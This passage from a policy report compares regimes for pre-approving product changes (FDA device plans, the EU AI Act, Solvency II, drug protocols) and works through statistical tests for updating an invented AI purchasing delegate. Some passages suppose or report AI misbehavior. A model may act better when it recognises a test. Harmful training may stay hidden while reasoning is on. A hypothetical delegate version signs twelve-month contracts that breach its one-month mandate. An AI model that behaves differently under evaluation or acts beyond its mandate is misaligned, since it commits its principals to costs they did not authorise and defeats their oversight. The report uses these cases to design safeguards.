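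*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The paper did not compare devices with and without a predetermined change control plan.

The 43 devices with plans in Dabek and colleagues' count are too few to show much about whether having a plan affects the risk of recall. At a recall rate of 4.8%, about two of them would be recalled. If having a plan doubled the risk, about four would be, but four or more recalls would also occur by chance about 15% of the time at the ordinary rate. FDA also authorized many of the devices with plans too recently for problems to have surfaced, since Ren and colleagues found that the median recall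 came 458 days after authorization.

The fair comparison for advance approval is FDA's ordinary review of changes, which has let serious problems through. According to RAPS, two heart leads, Sprint Fidelis and Riata, reached patients through supplements to devices that FDA had first approved in the mid-1990s. Each of those older devices had 80 or more supplements by 2012. Surgeons implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of people before the recalls of 2007 and 2011, and researchers linked the leads to multiple deaths.

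Medtech Insight's *Study* describes research led by the orthopedist Jonathan Durbin that links device modifications to recalls more generally. In one case, Cordis recalled a device for closing blood vessels because of a sterility problem, six weeks after FDA accepted a change to the device's sterilization dose. The research was observational, so it can't prove that the changes caused the recalls. It also mostly concerns physical devices, whose faults are harder to reverse than those in a software update. Still, these cases show that approving each change separately doesn't prevent harm from a long series of changes.

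Predetermined change control plans are good evidence that a regulator and a company can agree in advance on changes and tests, but not yet that the resulting updates are as safe as the ones FDA reviews individually.

### Adoption outside the United States

Other regulators have adopted the idea faster than manufacturers have. Japan introduced a similar scheme for medical devices in 2020, before Congress wrote PCCPs into US law. The regulators of the US, Canada and the UK published joint guiding principles in 2023. On August 6, 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published five principles. Under them, a plan should be limited to specific changes within the intended use, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and managed over the product's whole life.

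IMDRF can't bind its members, and it says that its document sets no requirements and that some countries may not accept such plans at all. The document covers only software, although IMDRF allows that other kinds of device could use plans too. IMDRF is more specific than FDA in calling for makers to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of their changes, which matters for bio-creep. It also warns that countries disagree about which changes need a new submission. A change that belongs in a US plan may therefore need no approval in one country and a full application in another.

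The EU's AI Act, which covers far more than medicine, has a similar rule. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, a company must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the company determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the company planned at that stage.

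The EU AI Act's rule on predetermined changes is easier to satisfy than FDA's scheme in one important way. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses the system itself. No outside body has to approve its list of changes, although national authorities can inspect the documentation later. Medical AI is usually assessed by a notified body, an organization that a government designates to assess products.

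The Act also doesn't specify how detailed the list must be, so a provider that wrote only "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" might or might not be covered. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes this gap, and also that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate rules for medical devices. The paper treats FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow.

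*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) identifies another omission in both the US and EU rules. Retraining a model by the same method can produce a better or worse version each time, so the current version's accuracy doesn't fully predict the next one's. Yet neither set of rules explicitly requires an estimate of how often the method will produce a version that fails. That estimate would help the bakery's owner plan, because if one in three new versions fails, the owner needs a fallback several times a year.

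The EU rule has no results to report because it hasn't taken practical effect. An amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems; Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law to July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* places medical devices in the later group. Buying flour isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rule wouldn't apply to the bakery's delegate even after those dates.

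### Insurers' risk models

Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' finances, has had a rule for changing insurers' capital models since it took effect in 2016. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Most insurers calculate the amount with a standard formula, but an insurer can use its own internal model if its national supervisor approves. Insurers revise these models as they collect data or start to sell new kinds of policy. A lower capital requirement frees money for other uses, so an insurer has a reason to favor changes that reduce it, much as a delegate's operator has a reason to favor a cheaper model.

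Under Article 115, the supervisor approves the insurer's policy for changing the model along with the model itself. The policy must specify which changes are major and which are minor. The insurer can make minor changes without prior approval if it follows the policy. Major changes, and any change to the policy itself, always need the supervisor's approval first. The supervisor has six months to decide once the application is complete.

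Insurers usually separate major from minor changes by both their effect on required capital and their type, such as a new method for modeling earthquakes. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, also expects them to consider the combined effect of several minor changes. Suppose a policy treats a 5% fall in required capital as major, and an insurer makes three changes that each reduce it by 2%. Together they reduce it by about 5.9%, so the third change would need approval even though it is small. The bakery owner could use the same kind of trigger, requiring the operator to come back to her when the delegate's total loss since her last full review passes a set limit.

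This scheme supports a narrower kind of advance consent than a PCCP, because an insurer has to return to its supervisor for every major change, even one it predicted years earlier. The cautious list suggested for the bakery is closer to the insurers' arrangement, because it requires fresh consent for new model generations.

Many insurers also rely on models that another company updates, a problem FDA is only beginning to address. Specialist firms, for example, sell models that estimate losses from hurricanes and floods. In 2011, before Solvency II applied, a new version of one widely used US hurricane model sharply raised many insurers' estimated losses, although their policies and the buildings they covered had not changed. Under Article 126 of Solvency II, using an outside model doesn't excuse an insurer from the requirements for internal models. The insurer has to understand and validate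 a new version, and apply its own change policy, before relying on it. It can do this because it normally decides when to switch.

Evidence about results is limited. While Solvency II was in force in the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority monitored "model drift", the danger that an internal model's capital requirement gradually falls out of line with the insurer's risks. It asked insurers with approved models to report the standard formula's result as well, so that it had a reference the insurers' own changes couldn't affect. Keeping the test results from an AI delegate's first version as a baseline for later versions is the same precaution.

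EIOPA has compared insurers' internal models and found considerable differences in how much capital they require for the same investments. Some of this variation reflects real differences between insurers, and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of minor model changes. There appears to be no published count of minor changes that later proved harmful. A bad model may go unnoticed for decades, since the event it is meant to prepare for should happen about once in 200 years.

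### Manufacturing changes to medicines

Drug companies have used advance agreements for longer. Moving production to another factory or replacing equipment can alter a medicine, so FDA sorts such changes by their potential to harm the product. For a major change, the company files a supplement and waits for approval before selling anything made the new way. For a moderate change, it also files a supplement but can start selling after 30 days unless FDA objects, or in some cases immediately. It reports minor changes once a year.

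A comparability protocol describes a planned manufacturing change, the tests that will compare the medicine before and after it, and the acceptance criteria. FDA approves the protocol with the original application or in a later supplement. If the product meets the criteria after the change, FDA may let the company report the change in a lower reporting category. For example, a move to a new factory that would have needed approval beforehand might need only 30 days' notice. If the product fails, the company can't use the easier route, but it can still file an ordinary supplement to argue for the change.

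FDA's regulations have allowed these protocols since 1997 for biological products and since 2004 for other drugs. European regulators accept a similar document, called a post-approval change management protocol, and a 2019 international guideline encouraged other countries to do the same.

The company usually still tells FDA about each change before or when it starts selling the new product, and sends FDA the test results, which a device maker with a PCCP would keep in its own files. The notice suggested for the bakery owner is closer to this notice to FDA than to a PCCP, because it gives her the test results and time to object.

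Companies benefit from starting to sell sooner, but there appears to be no public comparison of defects or recalls after changes made under a protocol and after changes made in the ordinary way. The long use of these protocols suggests that regulators haven't found them unworkable, but it can't show that no patient has been harmed, because a problem might never be traced to a change in the factory.

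The anemia drug Eprex shows how hard the testing can be, although it wasn't changed under one of these protocols. In 1998 the manufacturer replaced a stabilizing ingredient in the version sold outside the US. Over the next few years, some kidney patients taking it developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Researchers have disagreed about how the change contributed. The reaction was so rare that an ordinary-sized clinical trial would probably have missed it, just as practice negotiations can miss a delegate's rare mistakes.

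### What the schemes have in common

The four schemes differ most in how much the company can do without returning to anyone:

| Scheme | Who approves in advance | What the company may then do | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCCP for US medical devices | FDA | Release listed changes, including significant ones, that pass their tests | Few plans; no data on harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Often the provider itself; for most medical AI, a notified body | Make changes described at the first assessment | None; rules not yet in effect |
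| Solvency II, Article 115 | National insurance supervisor | Make minor changes under its policy | Supervisors have watched for gradual drift; no count of harmful changes |
| Comparability protocols for medicines | FDA or another medicines regulator | Make a planned change with less review | Decades of use; no clear comparison with ordinary changes |

All of them apply to a product with a narrow purpose fixed in advance. A lung program looks for signs of one disease, an insurer's model estimates required capital, and a drug has to remain the same drug. This makes it clear what a test should measure. A delegate that only buys flour has a purpose almost as narrow, but an owner would struggle to write criteria covering all the work of a general assistant that also answers letters and hires staff.

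The company that wants to make the change is also under supervision. It keeps records that an official can inspect, and if it breaks the rules it can lose a product's authorization, permission to use a model or the right to sell at all. Supervision is weakest under the EU AI Act, where many providers will assess themselves and an authority may check only later. In the bakery's case, there is no supervision unless the owner's contract with the operator creates it.

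In each case the company also decides when the change takes effect. A device maker can hold back a version that fails, a drug company can keep the old equipment running, and an insurer can keep using last year's hurricane model while it studies the new one. A delegate built on someone else's model is more likely to lack this control than any other feature these cases share, although a company can control which version it uses without owning the model, as insurers do.

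The US device, insurance and medicines schemes also generally require the company to get approval before changing the plan itself, just as the bakery's operator would need the owner's agreement to change the tests.

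## A worked advance authorization for a purchasing delegate

A company that maintains office buildings uses an AI delegate to buy cleaning supplies, light bulbs and spare parts. The delegate asks several suppliers for prices, negotiates a little and places the order. It places 2,000 orders a month, averaging about $100 each. Its mandate limits each order to $500 and the monthly total to $200,000, and forbids contracts longer than one month. The company, its authorization and its figures are invented, and no law requires or recognizes such an authorization.

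Real companies have begun to delegate this kind of buying. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that customers of Amazon's marketplace for business software can now give an agent a budget and decide which purchases need a person's approval. An executive at Vanta, which automates compliance work, told Shao that he expects agents to handle more of the small, high-volume purchases entirely on their own, but that deals of seven figures or more will always involve a person.

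### The authorization

The document has three parts, modeled on those of a PCCP. The operator, which sells the delegate, has agreed to follow it. The first two parts read:

> Part 1: Permitted changes (January 1 to December 31)
>
> 1. The operator may move the delegate to a later, fixed version of the same model series, reword its instructions, add read-only price sources, or change how long the model reasons before it answers.
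> 2. The operator may test at most four updates, including any that fail.
> 3. No update may change the mandate. If a new version does better only by going outside the mandate, the operator tells the company and does not release it.
>
> Part 2: Tests
>
> 4. The new version must complete 3,000 practice purchases, based on the company's past orders, without breaching the mandate. An attempted breach counts even if other software blocks it.
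> 5. On 795 of these purchases, chosen at random beforehand, the operator compares the new version's prices first with those of the original version and then with those of the latest accepted version. The new version passes if the upper confidence limit for its extra cost is below 1 percentage point in both comparisons. A purchase it fails to make counts at list price.
> 6. A version that passes handles one new purchase in ten for two weeks, then all new purchases.

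Part 3 lists the main risks and what the operator will do about each:

| Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Practice purchases contain too few traps | Add 200 written cases, such as a discount for a longer contract; any breach fails the version |
| The provider changes the model but not its name | Rerun 100 practice purchases every week |
| The model behaves better in tests than in use | Compare its conduct in the two-week trial with its conduct in the tests |
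| The new version breaches the mandate in use | Return to the last accepted version after three breaches in a month |
| A bad version has already signed contracts | Pause new orders and send the company a list; every contract ends within a month |

Failed updates count toward the four because the price test allows for four chances of error. If the operator could discard failures and keep trying, a bad version would eventually pass by luck.

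Four updates a year, or one every three months, may be too few for some buyers. The head of AWS Marketplace told Shao that people "can't wait three months" for the latest AI tools. But a delegate that orders light bulbs doesn't need every new model, and the company can approve an urgent security fix separately.

The list includes changes in reasoning time because of an experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. An operator might shorten the reasoning to save money, and the company would then be relying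 on behavior that nobody had tested.

Kaplan also describes a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The weekly rerun is meant to catch such changes, but with 100 purchases it can detect only large ones. It would probably reveal a sudden price rise of 3 points but miss a rise of 1 point.

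### What 3,000 purchases without a breach can show

If a version breaches its mandate at a rate r, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent purchases is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 purchases, that chance is about 5%, so a test of 3,000 purchases with no breach puts the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of purchases gives about the same limit.

At 2,000 orders a month, a breach rate of 0.1% still means about two breaches a month. Ordinary software can block an order above $500, so the likely breaches are subtler, such as splitting an $800 purchase into two orders or missing a clause that renews a contract automatically. The company could probably tolerate two of these a month. To show that breaches happen less than once in ten months, it would need about 60,000 purchases without a breach.

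The rule will also reject some good versions. A version that breaches its mandate once in 10,000 orders has about a 26% chance of failing. But in real use, that version would almost never reach three breaches in a month, so the company would rarely send it back by mistake. A version that breached once in 200 orders would nearly always reach three in a month.

The 95% applies to each update separately. To limit the chance of error across all four updates to 5%, the operator would need about 4,400 clean purchases for each update.

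The calculation also assumes that the purchases are independent. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings, but counts the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. Suppose the operator wrote 500 purchases in six wordings each to reach 3,000. If a version treated every wording of a purchase alike, the test would contain only 500 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 0.6%, or 12 breaches a month. Basing the cases on six weeks of the company's real orders largely avoids this problem.

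### How many purchases the price test needs

For each of the 795 purchases, the operator calculates how much more the new version paid than the old one, as a percentage of the old version's price. The new version might save 10% on one purchase and pay 6% more on the next. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The 1-point margin equals $2,000 a month if the company spends its full $200,000.

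The number of purchases needed is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (M − d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, M is the margin, and d is the true loss that the planner expects from the new version. The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, reflect the errors the company will tolerate. It accepts a 5% chance, over the whole year, of passing a version that is really a full point dearer. It splits this over four updates, so each gets 1.25% and z₁ is 2.241. It also wants a version exactly as good as the old one to have a 90% chance of passing, which makes z₂ 1.282. With d at zero:

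n = (2.241 + 1.282)² × 8² / 1² = 795, rounded up

The upper confidence limit is then the observed cost increase plus 0.64 points (2.241 × 8 / √795). A version can pass only if its observed cost increase is at most 0.36 points.

The test needs so many purchases because the margin is small compared with the spread of the differences. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the plan for a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, uses a similar formula for two separate groups of patients. With a margin of 5 units and a standard deviation of 13, the trial needs only 107 patients in each group.

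Setting d to zero is conventional, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains, but it is optimistic for an update that accepts slightly higher prices in exchange for something else. A version whose prices are truly 0.3 points higher would pass only about 59% of the time. Giving it a 90% chance of passing would take 1,622 purchases.

The standard deviation should come from a pilot test. *Assessment of minimum discard volume for central venous catheter sampling*, a study of blood samples from children receiving transplants, used pilot data this way. Its three paired comparisons had standard deviations from about 125 to 154, a difference large enough to raise the required sample size by half. The operator should therefore recalculate the confidence limit using the standard deviation from each test. If it were 10 points, the limit would be the observed loss plus 0.80, and a version with an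 observed loss of 0.3 points would fail.

Having both versions make the same purchases saves a great deal of testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the same purchases are expensive for both versions. Suppose each version's price, relative to the list price, has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the two versions made different purchases, the operator would need about 5,600 purchases from each.

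Related cases can distort this test too. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. If the 795 purchases came from only a few practice suppliers, the 0.64-point error could grow to nearly 2 points. The operator should use many suppliers and group purchases by supplier when calculating the error.

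Counting a missed purchase at list price serves the same purpose as scoring a missed deal as zero in the bakery's practice negotiations. FDA similarly asks device makers whether their main analysis will include every patient or exclude some.

### Checking the test before relying on it

A test that can't tell good versions from bad ones will pass almost any version. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls the ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". Without it, two treatments look more alike than they are. For example, if the practice suppliers never lowered their prices, a skilled negotiator and a careless one would pay the same.

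The operator can check for this before it tests any update. It first runs the original version twice on the 795 purchases, a comparison Kaplan calls a null test. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the two runs should fall within 0.56 points of zero 19 times out of 20. The operator then tells the original to accept every supplier's first offer and runs it again. If the test doesn't show that this weakened version pays more, the operator needs to improve the practice suppliers.

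The mock shop of Allouah and colleagues can be used to generate purchases with a known right answer. In some of their tests, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price gap was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time. Current models may do better, but an error rate of this size matters when the margin is only 1 point.

The operator should also shuffle the offers, because an update can change which positions a model favors. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of products to the top row.

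These checks can't show whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. The two-week trial gives some evidence on that, but it covers only about 90 orders. Even if none of them involved a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Three candidate updates

During the year, the operator tests three new versions, with these results:

| | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
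|---|---|---|---|
| Price compared with the original | 0.3 points dearer | 0.6 points dearer | 1.5 points cheaper |
| Upper limit against the original | 0.94 | 1.24 | −0.86 |
| Upper limit against the latest accepted version | 0.94 | 0.94 | −1.16 |
| Breaches in 3,000 purchases | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Result | Passes | Fails | Goes to the company |

The first candidate passes because its upper limit is below 1 point. If the observed loss is real, it will cost the company about $600 a month. The operator may want the update because the new model is cheaper to run, and the company could reasonably ask for a lower fee in return.

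If a typical purchase takes two days, the delegate has about 130 negotiations open when the update begins. The original version finishes all of them. For the first two weeks, it also handles 90% of new purchases, and the first candidate handles the rest.

The second candidate is 0.3 points more expensive than the first and would pass, with a limit of 0.94, if the operator compared it only with the first. But it is 0.6 points more expensive than the original and fails that comparison, with a limit of 1.24. Comparing each candidate with the original guards against bio-creep. The operator makes this comparison first, as in the BAC rule of Feng and colleagues, so the comparison with the first candidate doesn't require a further split of the 1.25%.

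The estimated loss of 0.6 is less than the 1 the company agreed to accept, but the real loss could be larger than 1. With the same observed loss and about 2,010 purchases, the candidate would have passed. However, the operator can't add purchases after seeing the result, because extending the test after every narrow failure would let through more bad versions than the 1.25% allows. If it expects a close result, it should choose the larger sample beforehand.

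Nothing changes for suppliers when the second candidate fails. The first candidate, now the delegate's current version, handles both open and new negotiations. The operator records the failure and has two tests left.

The original and the new version must be tested with the same practice suppliers for the comparison to be fair. If real prices have risen since January, the operator should update its practice suppliers and run the original again. If the provider has withdrawn the original, the operator can't rerun it and has to keep using the old practice suppliers and the stored results, so the test will resemble the real market less and less.

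The third candidate is outside the authorization, although it looks like the best of the three and easily passes the price test. In 450 of the 3,000 practice purchases, it broke the one-month limit by signing a twelve-month contract in return for a 10% discount. Those discounts account for its entire saving, so within the limit it is probably no cheaper than the original.

The company might still want the discounts, worth about $3,000 a month. But if the delegate signed long contracts as often as it did in the tests, it would sign about 300 in its first month. If each repeated a $100 order every month for a year, the company would owe about $324,000. That exceeds the monthly limit, and the company would still be committed to paying long after it could have stopped a bad version. As with FDA's patient monitor, nobody designed the tests to judge the new ability.

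Clause 3 therefore sends the decision to the company. The company can keep the one-month limit, and the operator can use its last test on a version with clearer instructions. It could instead change the mandate, perhaps to allow twelve-month contracts worth up to $30,000 in total for goods it will certainly need. That would require a new authorization and new tests, including one of whether the delegate notices a clause that lets the supplier raise the price halfway through the year.

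The third candidate handles no real negotiations while the company decides. The current version continues to handle them and declines any twelve-month offer, as before. If the company later changes the mandate, purchases already under way should finish under the old terms unless an employee approves a longer contract.

### The same tests with 50 orders a month

A smaller company using the same delegate might place only 50 orders a month. It would need just as many practice purchases for the same standards, because the formulas depend on the margin, the spread and the tolerated error, not on how often the company buys. The table assumes $100 an order and $20,000 for each test, the figure used earlier for a thorough test of the bakery's delegate:

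| | 2,000 orders a month | 50 orders a month |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in a year | $2.4 million | $60,000 |
| Yearly cost of paying 1 point more | $24,000 | $600 |
| Breaches at a rate of 0.1% | 2 a month | 1 in 20 months |
| Time to place 3,000 real orders | 6 weeks | 5 years |
| Four tests a year, paid for alone | 3.3% of spending | 133% of spending |
| Four tests a year, shared by 2,000 customers | $40 | $40 |

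Even the larger company would find it hard to justify paying for the tests alone. They cost $80,000 a year, more than three times what it would lose by overpaying by 1 point all year. If the tests stopped an update that made the company pay 5 points more, they would recover their cost only if it would otherwise have used that version for at least eight months. With 2,000 orders a month, it would probably notice the higher prices sooner.

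The smaller company could relax its standards. A margin of 3 points would cost it at most $150 a month, and the price test would need only 89 purchases. If it accepted one breach every three months, it would need 450 purchases without a breach instead of 3,000. But even if the cost of testing fell in proportion, to about $3,000 each, four tests would still cost a fifth of its yearly spending.

### Sharing the tests among customers

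Companies that buy software already share something similar. A SOC 2 report, which Shao describes, is an outside auditor's assessment of a vendor's security controls. The vendor can give the same report to many customers, so they don't each have to audit the vendor themselves. The head of Drata, a compliance company, told Shao that an AI agent can check a vendor's documents against each of a customer's requirements and quote the passage that supports its conclusion.

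An assessor could test each version of a purchasing delegate once and publish the breaches, price differences and confidence limits. Each customer would still choose its own pass mark. The second candidate fails the company's 1-point margin, but a small company with a 3-point margin could accept it on the same evidence. Software could compare the published results with each customer's authorization.

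The shared report would have to name the exact model version, instructions and reasoning setting. A SOC 2 report can cover controls that stay much the same for months, but a change to a delegate's instructions could make an earlier test irrelevant. If the operator writes special instructions for each customer, or trains the model further on each customer's past orders, the shared test no longer covers the delegates those customers use. Customers who want to share the cost therefore have to accept a fairly standard delegate. They can still set their own limits on price and contract length if the shared test includes many different limits.

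Each customer could add a few cases about its own rules, such as suppliers it refuses to use. Passing a hundred cases without a breach would show only that the breach rate for those rules is below about 3%, but the cases would catch a version that regularly ignored the rules.

Sharing also makes a missed fault more serious, because the fault reaches every customer at once. A small company that sees one breach every 20 months might dismiss it as bad luck, so the operator should collect breach reports from all its customers.

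Suppliers would have more reason to study a delegate that many companies use. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. In a quarter of the experiments, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Each run of the shared test should include new descriptions written to appeal to AI buyers.

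Whether a small company can afford all this depends mostly on how many customers its operator has. With 2,000 customers, each would pay a trivial $40 a year. With 20, each would pay $4,000, which is less than 0.2% of the larger company's spending but nearly 7% of the smaller one's. The smaller company would then be better off lowering the delegate's spending limit and having an employee read all 50 orders each month.
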